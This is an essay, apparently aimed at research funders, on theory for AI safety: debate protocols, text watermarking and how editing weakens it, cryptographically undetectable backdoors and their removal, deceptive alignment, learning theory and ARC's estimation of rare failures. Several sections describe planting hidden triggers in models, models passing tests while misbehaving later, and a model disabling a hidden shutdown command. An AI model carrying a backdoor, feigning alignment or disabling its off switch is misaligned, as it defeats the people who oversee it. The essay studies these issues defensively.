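Developers have used a method similar to debate on a large scale in mathematics. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* cites DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model whose training had one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism. It is surprising that debate succeeded first in mathematics, because proofs are the kind of fragile argument that the stability condition rules out. Either the condition is stricter than practice requires, or short exchanges work for reasons the theory does not cover.

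### Problems for a small grant

Several of the problems that the Alignment Project lists for complexity theorists would suit a postdoc and a student on $200,000 a year:

- Reduce the amount of computing that Bob needs in prover-estimator debate, or prove that he needs it.
- Let debaters answer each other's points again, as in the original version, without bringing back obfuscated arguments.
- Define honesty as something weaker than being right, so that debate could at least bring out a model's best guess when nobody can be certain.
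- Find rules that still work when human judges all make the same mistake.

The last may be the most valuable. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests making a task more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with careless mistakes, but the Alignment Project points out that judges' biases are strongly correlated. If most people share a misconception, asking more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

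A funder should update the list before using it. It dates from 2025 and includes the question of whether the definition of stability is right, but the authors have since corrected that definition, and the 2026 lower bound partly resolves the question. An afternoon with one of the authors would probably be enough to remove the outdated problems.

The most useful project might be an empirical study of how stable real arguments are, which nobody seems to have measured. A theorist could take 200 tasks that people want AI systems to do, such as literature reviews, security audits and policy analyses, and ask experts to break each one into subclaims. The theorist would then calculate ρ for each task. At five hours a task and $100 an hour, the experts would cost $100,000, and the project would need very little computing.

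The typical value of ρ would largely determine whether debate is practical. If ρ is typically 4, a five-level argument needs about a thousand debates for each lie that Bob can expect to catch. If it is 20, the argument needs 3.2 million, and the lower bound rules out any much more efficient protocol that treats human judgement as a black box.

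## Cryptography for marking AI output and knowing the limits of inspection

Cryptographers can produce numbers that look random to everyone except the holder of a secret key. A developer can use such numbers to mark a model's text so that only a key-holder can detect the mark. A dishonest developer can use related mathematics to hide behaviour in a model so that no inspector can find it. The marking method is the clearest case so far of a theorist's AI safety idea reaching a product.

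### How Aaronson's watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate for the next token a probability, then draws one at random. Soon after starting at OpenAI in 2022, Aaronson found a way to replace the random draw with a calculation, which he explained in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023):

1. For each candidate, a function combines a secret key with the last few tokens and the candidate itself to give a number *r* between 0 and 1. Without the key, *r* looks random.
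2. The program raises *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the candidate's probability.
3. The candidate with the largest result becomes the next token.

Suppose the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.7 and "couch" 0.3, and their values of *r* are 0.5 and 0.8. Their scores are 0.5^(1/0.7) = 0.37 and 0.8^(1/0.3) = 0.48, so the model writes "couch". Across all possible values of *r*, "sofa" still wins 70 per cent of the time. The chance that the score for "couch" is below *x* is *x*^0.3, and the score for "sofa" has probability density 0.7*x*^(−0.3), so the chance that "sofa" wins is

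∫₀¹ *x*^0.3 × 0.7*x*^(−0.3) d*x* = 0.7

The powers of *x* cancel, as they do with any number of candidates. Fu (2024), in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method*, gives an elementary proof and notes that the method is essentially the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way of drawing random samples.

Someone with the key can recalculate *r* for every token in a text. The values average 0.5 in ordinary writing and more in marked writing, because a large *r* makes a token more likely to be chosen. For a chosen token of probability *p*, the average is 1/(1 + *p*). This gives 0.59 for "sofa" and 0.77 for "couch", or 0.64 overall. About one in 150 unmarked texts would average 0.64 or more over 25 choices like this one. Over 100 choices, fewer than one in a million would.

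Detection therefore improves with length, but only if the model had more than one plausible next token at some steps. A token with a probability of 1 is chosen whatever its *r*, so it provides no evidence of the watermark. If every choice were between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, a detector that averaged *r* would need about 37,000 tokens to reach the same statistical confidence as 100 tokens with a 70% to 30% split. A better scoring rule would need fewer, but short factual answers will always be hard to mark. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) addresses the problem of predictable text.

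Editing also weakens the mark. *Watermarking Notes* explains that *r* depends on only a few earlier tokens so that changing one word does not remove the mark from the rest of the text. But suppose *r* depends on a token and the four before it, and someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random. All five are unchanged only 24 per cent of the time (0.75^5), so detecting the mark with the same confidence would require a text about eighteen times as long.

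### From OpenAI to European law

OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's method. According to Aaronson, the company worried that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind put a method he calls "extremely similar" into its Gemini models. It is part of SynthID, a family of hidden marks for images, video, audio and text, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining SynthID*. In late 2025, people still had to apply to use Google's detector, and Google approved few of them, which frustrated professors who wanted to check their students' essays.

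The European Union then required companies, under Article 50(2) of its AI Act, to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, reported that the labelling rules would apply to companies from 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, according to Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*.

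The large developers responded within weeks of each other:

- Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.
- OpenAI set out its plans on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, with researchers first in line for the detector. Its watermark, textGrain, covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and business customers elsewhere can opt in, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*.
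- Google opened its detector to everyone on 7 October, which Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, warned that it cannot catch every fake. Text is missing from that headline's list, so the professors may still be waiting.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 per cent of watermarked 200-token passages when it is set to flag no more than 1 per cent of unmarked ones. Suppose a university checks 10,000 passages of that length and ChatGPT wrote 1,000 of them, all watermarked. The detector would correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag 90. If students had changed a quarter of the words in the ChatGPT passages, it would correctly flag only 170 and still wrongly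 flag 90, so about a third of its flags would be false.

Aaronson's watermarking scheme keeps each token's probability exactly as the model gave it. This is a counterexample to the argument, made by some critics of the European rules, that watermarks must make writing worse because they influence word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's transparency code, made a weaker claim in reply to the critics, that quality suffers only below about 200 tokens.

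Watermarking is a strong example of how little theory research can cost. One theorist had the idea within months, and even a year of a postdoc's time would have cost only $121,000. But OpenAI took about four years to put a watermark in ChatGPT's text, and did so when the law required one. The theorist's counterfactual effect is also uncertain, because the Gumbel-max trick was already familiar in machine learning and someone else might well have thought of using it for watermarking.

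Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment also question the relevance of watermarking, telling him that they want to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity and care less about term papers. He replies that watermarking raises the general question of whether a developer can mark an AI so that people can always recognise its output. A reliable mark could help investigators trace harmful text to the model that wrote it, but it would not prevent the model from producing that text.

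### What later theorems add

Aaronson's scheme gives the right probability for each choice taken alone, but the candidates get the same values of *r* whenever the same few tokens recur, so someone who collected many answers could notice the pattern. Theorists therefore look for undetectable watermarks. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which no efficient algorithm without the key can tell marked output from ordinary output, even if it chooses the prompts and adapts them as it goes.

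A watermark needs redundancy to survive editing, but redundancy creates patterns that can make the watermark detectable. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) achieved both robustness and undetectability by building error-correcting codes that look random to anyone without the key. Such codes add redundancy so that a message survives damage. The resulting watermark survives cropping and a fixed rate of random substitutions and deletions, however long the text. The proof assumes that certain problems are hard, chiefly learning parity with noise, which means recovering a hidden rule from many yes-or-no answers when some are wrong.

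*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that pseudorandom codes are also necessary for robust, undetectable watermarks, because in a formal sense any such watermark is itself a pseudorandom code. The paper also considers people who choose their edits deliberately. If they can consult the detector, a watermark needs a stronger code to withstand their edits than it would if the detector were private, which is a reason for caution about making text detectors public.

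Someone could also forge a company's watermark, so that text its model never wrote tests positive. *Unforgeable Watermarks* addresses this by using separate keys for marking and checking.

All these guarantees concern the tokens, so they don't cover a translation that keeps the ideas but replaces every token. Aaronson would like a watermark in the ideas, but he does not know how to define one precisely or whether one is possible.

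### Behaviour that no inspector can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of customers and finds it accurate. The company may still have kept a secret key for altering any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

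The paper has two main theorems about whether the bank could detect the backdoor. A third theorem, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), extends the idea to deeper networks.

| Theorem | Models covered | What the inspector sees | What the inspector cannot do | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first | Any classifier | Answers to queries | Find one input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Secure digital signatures exist |
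| 2022, second | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Everything, including the weights and training data | Tell whether the model has a backdoor | Certain problems about lattices or graphs are hard |
| 2026 | Deep networks that meet three conditions | All the weights | Do much better than guessing, even with unlimited computing | Lattice problems are hard (needed only to show that outsiders cannot match the key-holder) |

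The 2022 paper also rules out some ways to certify that a classifier is safe. Researchers try to train robust classifiers, which small changes to an input cannot fool. If a training method achieved this but a trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in the resulting classifier, an inspector could not tell whether the classifier was robust or whether the key-holder could fool it on every input. Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability" when a client outsources training.

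That was too strong for the second theorem. Aaronson said in his 2025 talk that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had found technical issues with the paper. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one of these issues and thank Christ and Gunn for it. The 2022 paper proved that nobody could detect the backdoor but did not check whether the key gave its holder any special power. In one of the two constructions it does not, because an outsider can fool the model more effectively without the key. The bank's inspector would still find no backdoor, but the key would give the company little to sell.

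The 2026 theorem fills this gap for a different kind of attack, in which the key-holder finds two very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. The key-holder's advantage grows exponentially with how strongly the first layer compresses its input. Such pairs also exist for honestly trained models of this type, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time.

The three conditions are restrictive. The first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Large language models normally learn their first layer, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Other theorists' constructions cover a class of language models with much heavier cryptography, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical.

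The result also has a benign use. A developer could plant a key in a model and later reveal a short proof that it had trained the model. Outsiders could verify the proof but not fake it. Unlike a watermark on the output, this would mark the model itself.

### Removing what nobody can detect

A client who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

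The method develops an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers on a very large clock face and gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of sums, including the one you need. To find *x* + *y*, you can pick a random number *u*, ask the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then ask it to add the two results. These three questions look random, and the program gets all three right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85^3). If you repeat this 101 times with different values of *u*, the majority answer will be right about 99 per cent of the time, even if you don't know which sums the program gets wrong.

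Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work on machine-learning models if the correct answers have a simple structure, such as being close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. This holds for any model, even one designed to be malicious. They also prove that no such method works for every kind of data. Nobody has shown that correct answers to chatbot requests have this kind of structure, so the result is promising but far from practical use.

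The 2022 paper suggests another approach, which is to verify the training itself. The trainer would prove that it had run an agreed procedure correctly, including its random choices. This takes the trainer considerably more work than ordinary training, and it doesn't help a client who is also paying for the trainer's expertise in designing the procedure.

Removing a backdoor without detecting it could also work against the developer. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson called the off switch perhaps the most basic idea in alignment. He has since suggested that a developer could hide a shutdown command in a model's weights where the model could not find it. But the model might disable the command without finding it, just as a client might remove a backdoor. Aaronson has therefore proposed that theorists instead try to define a backdoor that a model can remove only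 by giving up capabilities it would otherwise preserve.

### What an impossibility result is worth

Suppose a funder plans to spend $5 million on software that would certify any model as free of hidden behaviour by examining its weights. After the funder has spent $1 million, a theorist might prove that no such software can exist, freeing the other $4 million for something else. A year of a postdoc's time costs $121,000, so it would pay for itself if it had more than a 3 per cent chance of producing this proof. If half of the $4 million would have bought something useful anyway, such as a tool that catches careless attackers, the chance would have to exceed 6 per cent.

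The saving could be larger if regulators were about to rely on the certificates. A company that had passed an inspection might release a dangerous model with fewer precautions than if nobody had inspected it. The theorem would give regulators a reason to ask for both access to the finished weights and evidence about how the company trained the model.

An impossibility result also shows researchers which assumption they have to drop. The 2022 theorems concern detection, and the work on removal began when researchers noticed that a client may not need to detect anything. But a wrong or overstated impossibility theorem can also cost money if it leads funders to reject methods that would have worked. As with the debate theorem, it is worth paying a second group to check the result before changing a budget because of it.

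### Whether the theorems describe real models

The theorems show that some models can have behaviour that no efficient inspector can detect, but not that ordinary training produces such models. Problems that are intractable in the worst case are often manageable in the cases that arise in practice.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers the best evidence for optimism. It studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Suppose 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model a secret rule for when to misbehave. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn the rule equally well. Such an attacker therefore cannot teach a model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

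Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, but when learning the secret was as hard as a known cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. None of his experiments produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

This result does not contradict the earlier theorems, because their attackers can do more than choose labels. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the bad behaviour. Kaneko states that access to the weights does not by itself supply them. An inspector worried about a model that behaves well in every test has no such examples, and this case matters most for alignment.

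*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why neither kind of result settles the case of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training for reasons that will later lead it to behave badly. Nobody planted the behaviour, so a theorist who uses backdoors to study it has to treat ordinary training as the attacker. If that attacker has no limits, it always wins, and any particular limit placed on it may be unrealistic.

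Bogdanov and colleagues give some reason to worry even when there is no attacker. Cryptographic systems usually need careful design, and small changes can ruin them, but a random compressing layer, which engineers use for ordinary purposes, contains problems as hard as those behind modern encryption. Hidden structure of this kind might therefore appear by accident, although nobody has shown that it leads to harmful behaviour.

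The most useful theorem for a safety funder would cover networks that learn all their layers by ordinary training, and an inspector who has the weights but no examples of misbehaviour. Proving that inspection can or cannot work in this setting would help the funder decide how much to spend on it. At the university prices used earlier, a theorist and an experimenter could work on the problem together for about $317,000 a year.

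## Learning theory and heuristic arguments for predicting behaviour

An inspector who cannot find hidden behaviour in a model might still be able to predict how often the model will misbehave. Learning theorists try to predict this from the training data and the training method. Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to calculate it from the model's weights.

### What a set of examples can guarantee

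Suppose a program learns to recognise spam by choosing, from a finite list of rules, one that classifies every example email correctly. Classical learning theory gives a number of examples that is enough to trust the chosen rule on new emails:

*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here *m* is the number of examples, |*H*| is the number of rules on the list, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with a rule worse than that. The proof takes three steps:

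1. A rule with an error rate above ε classifies *m* random examples correctly with a probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than e^(−ε*m*).
2. The chance that at least one bad rule on the list passes is therefore below |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

If 100 yes-or-no settings define each rule, the list has 2^100 rules, or about 10^30. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives (69.3 + 4.6) / 0.01, or about 7,400 examples. This is enough because a rule that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has only about a 5 in 10^33 chance of getting all 7,400 right, so even among 10^30 such rules, probably none would.

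The formula is much less useful for large neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so by the formula it would need 1.1 trillion examples. A developer with 100,000 labelled examples of acceptable behaviour would have about one eleven-millionth of that.

The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, but large networks often do well on new data after seeing far fewer. The formula has to hold for every possible setting of the weights, whereas training reaches some settings much more easily than others. A more useful theory would have to account for which settings training tends to reach.

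### Inputs from a different source

The guarantee also assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. Suppose one kind of request makes up one in 10,000 training examples but half of all requests after release. A model with an error rate of 0.01 per cent in training could be wrong about every request of this kind, and so about half of all requests after release.

To guarantee an error rate of 1 per cent after release, the developer would need an error rate of 2 in a million during training. For the list of 2^100 rules, that raises the number of examples needed from 7,400 to 37 million. If this kind of request never appeared in training, no number of examples would be enough.

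Aaronson sees alignment as a problem of out-of-distribution generalisation because of this gap between testing and release. He would like theorems that explain success on unfamiliar inputs as well as 1980s learning theory explained it on familiar ones.

Aaronson suggests two places to start, though neither has yet produced the theorem he wants. One is sparsity, the idea that a learned rule depends on only a few features of the input. For example, if a model refuses to help with weapons because of the subject alone, it should still refuse when someone asks in a different language. The other is the maximum-margin principle, the idea that training picks the boundary between two categories that stays as far as possible from the examples.

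UK AISI's *Learning Theory* approaches the problem through inductive bias, the tendencies in a training method that determine which rule a network learns when many fit the data. UK AISI is asking which design choices push a network most strongly towards helpful or deceptive behaviour. One known failure is the reversal curse, in which a model that learns that A is B often cannot infer that B is A. Researchers mostly explain such failures after the event, and UK AISI wants theories that could have predicted them.

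UK AISI also wants guarantees for agents that could run on real hardware. Some existing learning theory, including part of the background to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, concerns ideal learners that no computer could run. An asymptotic guarantee for such a learner could still suggest a good training method, but a developer could not apply the guarantee directly.

### Singular learning theory

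Singular learning theory, the branch that Timaeus applies to alignment, measures a network's complexity by how precisely its weights have to be set. Its main quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's loss, which measures how badly it does on the data. As *t* gets smaller, the share of weight settings with a loss within *t* of the lowest possible shrinks roughly in proportion to *t*^λ.

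For example, two models might each have a single weight, *w*, between −1 and 1. If the first has a loss of *w*² and the second a loss of *w*⁴, both have their lowest loss at *w* = 0.

| Loss | Learning coefficient | Share of settings within 0.0001 of the best |
|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 1/2 | 1% |
| *w*⁴ | 1/4 | 10% |

The second model is simpler in this sense, because ten times as many settings work. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. It can be much lower in a neural network, where many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

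The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs up all possible settings in light of the data. With *n* examples, such a learner prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of

*n* × loss + λ × ln *n*

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.101 and a λ of 50, and solution B has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 60. The learner prefers A until it has about 117,000 examples, then switches to B. Its loss falls by only 1 per cent, but it may now be solving the task in a completely different way. The developer would want to know about the switch if A did what the developer wants and B did whatever earns a high score.

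Researchers can estimate the learning coefficient near a model's current weights by nudging those weights at random and recording how much the loss rises. UK AISI suggests tracking this local learning coefficient, among other measurements, during training. It lists as an open problem whether the coefficient can predict when a model will gain a capability or become less honest. Another tool, called susceptibilities, might show which changes to the training data would produce a given change in behaviour.

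There are two reasons for doubt. Engineers train networks by adjusting the weights in small steps, not as Bayesian learners, and they use many tricks that theorists cannot yet explain. UK AISI acknowledges a "significant gap" between typical training and the theoretical models of it. The coefficient is also a single number that measures complexity, and an honest model could be as complex as one that only behaves well in tests. A sudden change in the coefficient may therefore show that a network has reorganised itself, but not whether it has become more dangerous.

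A fair test would be to train a hundred small models, some of which start to misbehave at a known point, and see whether the coefficient can be used to detect this earlier than ordinary behavioural tests. A theorist and an experimenter could probably do this together in a year.

### Why sampling misses rare failures

Developers usually run a model on a sample of inputs to estimate how often it fails. A model that fails on one input in a billion would fail about once a day if it answered a billion requests a day, but a developer who ran a million tests would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

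The developer would need 3 billion tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 100 billion to estimate the failure rate to within roughly 10 per cent. At a tenth of a cent per test, that would cost $3 million and $100 million, even if checking the answers were free. Ordinary training has the same weakness, since it cannot correct a failure that never occurs in the training sample.

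Knowing how a model works can make it much easier to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, so its probability is 10^−18. Measuring the conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, while waiting for the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18.

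The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If all three always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC therefore needs a reliable way to find out how the parts of a network depend on each other.

One of its researchers set out the whole plan in Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*:

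1. Watch the training process and record structure as it forms in the weights.
2. Turn this record into advice for an estimator, a program that calculates how the model will behave.
3. Use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output.
4. Train the model to bring that probability down.

The advice could be as long as the network itself and just as hard for a person to read. Most interpretability researchers want people to understand at least part of a network, but ARC only needs an algorithm that can use the advice. ARC's approach also depends on a separate detector to recognise catastrophic outputs, and a model cleverer than the detector might fool it.

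### Estimating behaviour without running the network

A heuristic argument starts by assuming that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only when both of its gates do, and each gate outputs 1 half the time. The first estimate is that the circuit outputs 1 a quarter of the time. If someone then points out that the second gate always outputs the opposite of the first, the estimate drops to zero.

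ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a circuit has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a first analysis suggests that its average output is zero. Someone then tests 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate still assumes that the untested inputs average zero, so it is 100 / 1,048,576, or about 0.0001.

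A model that behaves well only when someone tests it would also produce 100 good results, so the estimator should give an answer of 1 only when it has an explanation for why the circuit always outputs 1. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, with suitable advice, a mechanistic estimator can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing.

ARC's strongest published result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, and applies an activation function to the total, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output without running it on any input.

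Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the distribution of outputs one layer at a time. If a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If a neuron in the next layer receives two such outputs with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, its average input is about 0.12. The method also tracks how neurons vary together, and more detailed versions track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distributions depart from a bell curve.

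The table compares the squared error of the most efficient versions with that of sampling, for the same number of arithmetic operations on networks 256 neurons wide.

| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 | 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the advantage at high accuracy grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which do not include ReLU, but in experiments with ReLU the errors shrank with width as predicted. Depth is a bigger problem, because large language models have dozens of layers.

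The method did especially well on rare events. With enough computing for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000. It outperformed the alternatives down to about 1 in 57 million, so it would still be unable to reliably estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure, even in a small random network.

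Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The harder step is to update the estimate as training changes those weights. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not tried to optimise it for hardware. In a first test of training with the method, a small network learned to imitate a random one slightly less efficiently than it would have with the usual training method.

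The Alignment Project helped to fund this work, and ARC has since worked with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, to turn the problem into a contest. The prizes total $100,000, which is less than a postdoc costs for one year with 50 per cent overhead. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the last round used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and closed on 17 October 2026. For each network, entrants had enough computing power to run it about 65,000 times. A prize suits this problem because ARC had already defined a score that a computer can calculate.

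### Christiano's first bet: explanations exist

Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director, describes its programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every unexpected pattern they have found.

The no-coincidence conjecture is a precise version of this bet. ARC first stated it for random reversible circuits, which scramble 3*n* bits without losing information. There are 2^(2*n*) inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2^*n* chance of producing an output that also ends in *n* zeros, so on average 2^*n* of them should do so.

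If *n* is 10, the average is 1,024, and the chance that a random circuit has no such input is about 1 in 10^445. A circuit with none would therefore be an astonishing coincidence unless something about its structure explained it. The conjecture is that a fast checking program exists with two properties:

- For every circuit that has no such input, there is a short explanation that the checker accepts.
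- For 99 per cent of random circuits, there is no explanation that the checker accepts.

The second condition stops the checker from accepting everything, but leaves it room for some mistakes.

Neural networks are closer to what safety researchers care about, and the equivalent question is whether a network has any input that makes all its outputs negative. This works as a test only if a random network behaves like a random function. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out when this holds for networks whose weights are scaled so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer.

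Plain ReLU fails because a deep enough network gives nearly the same output for every input. For two unrelated inputs, the correlation between their signals is 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. A network this deep will usually have no all-negative output, so the absence of one is not a coincidence that needs explaining.

Dunbar and Aaronson showed that the correlation shrinks to zero with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve centred on zero, meets this condition. ReLU meets it after subtracting its average, which is

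∫₀^∞ *z* e^(−*z*²/2) / √(2π) d*z* = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

The paper gives the correct constant. Aaronson's written-up talk gives it as 1/√π, or about 0.56, which would make the correlation settle at about 0.29 instead of zero. The theorem also relies on an approximation for wide networks, and the width may have to grow exponentially with the depth.

The paper's statement of the conjecture for neural networks seems to need a correction too. The network has *n* input bits and *n* outputs, so each of the 2^*n* possible inputs has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of making every output negative, and the average number of inputs that do so is one. If the outputs behave like independent coin tosses, about 37 per cent of random networks will have no such input by chance. No checker could accept an explanation for every one of these networks and still accept none for 99 per cent of random networks. Aaronson's talk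 uses 2*n* input bits, which makes networks with no such input extremely rare again.

Aaronson doubts that the conjecture is true, though he and Dunbar describe themselves as agnostic in the paper. He suspects that when a network has this unlikely property, the usual reason may be "totally inscrutable and obfuscated". He likes the question because either answer would reveal something about the limits of interpretability.

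A proof of the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable traces in a network. But it would not show how to find the explanations, and it would apply to random networks, not trained ones. A disproof would suggest that inscrutable networks are common, which would be a reason to spend less on ARC's approach and more on limiting what AI systems can do.

### The second bet: someone can find them

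Christiano's second bet is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than producing it. He puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50". Mathematicians have found and explained many patterns by hand. Developers now use automatic training to produce far more complicated behaviour, and he hopes a similar automatic search could find the explanations. If the search took as much computing as the training, it would double the computing needed to build a model, which ARC thinks would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

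The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has so far had trouble explaining even tiny trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The three models in the table learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
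| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

ARC decides whether an explanation is complete by counting how much it leaves to coincidence. Explaining the smallest model involved checking the signs and sizes of its weights (14 bits of surprise), comparing four pairs of numbers (4 bits) and finding two pairs that matched to about one part in 2,048 (22 bits). The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than training needed to select the model, so ARC considers the explanation complete. The explanation also allowed the researchers to write simple weights by hand that give a perfect score.

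For the smallest model, the researchers could check every case. The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list, so they could not do this for the largest of the three. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. They then built a larger network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling.

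A network with a billion parameters is about 30 million times the size of the largest one that ARC more or less understands. This is evidence against the second bet, but it isn't decisive, because the researchers did much of the analysis by hand and ARC is betting on an automatic method.

ARC's researcher acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of how to find structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate, and writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Nobody has formulated a precise conjecture for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reason.

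ARC also has to deal with cryptographic results on hidden behaviour. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, no analysis of the finished network would help find hidden behaviour, so ARC wants to watch training as it happens.

A full record of training would be enormous, so Eric Neyman of ARC has asked whether short notes could always replace it. Aaronson has a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let *x* be a very long number that stands for the training record, and let the finished model be the remainder when *b*^*x* is divided by *N*. Someone then wants the remainder when *c*^*x* is divided by *N*, for some other number *c*.

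If *N* is 33, the remainders repeat every 20 powers. So if *x* is 1,003, the notes need to contain only the number 3, because 5^1003 leaves the same remainder as 5^3, which is 26. But if *N* is the product of two huge unknown primes, nobody knows how to find the length of the cycle without factoring *N*, so nobody knows how to write the notes. A quantum computer could factor *N*, so a lasting counterexample would need different mathematics.

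ARC has mostly designed its estimators for inputs that follow a simple formula, such as a bell curve, but no formula describes what people ask a chatbot. Training may have taught a model to fool its developers, but it has not influenced people's requests, so ARC is willing to learn about the requests by sampling. It has spent little time on this part of the plan.

### Dividing the work among small grants

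Some of ARC's programme would suit a funder of small grants well. ARC's researcher describes the search for new estimators as "extremely parallelizable". One academic could extend the existing work to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, while others studied different kinds of computation. ARC has already found methods that compete with sampling for a few other problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

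A postdoc and a student on $200,000 a year could take on one such problem. Recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step, might be a good choice. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than the ones it has solved, and thinks a solution might be major progress towards a general method. The work on real data is not ready to hand to outside researchers, because it still requires too much knowledge of ARC's approach.

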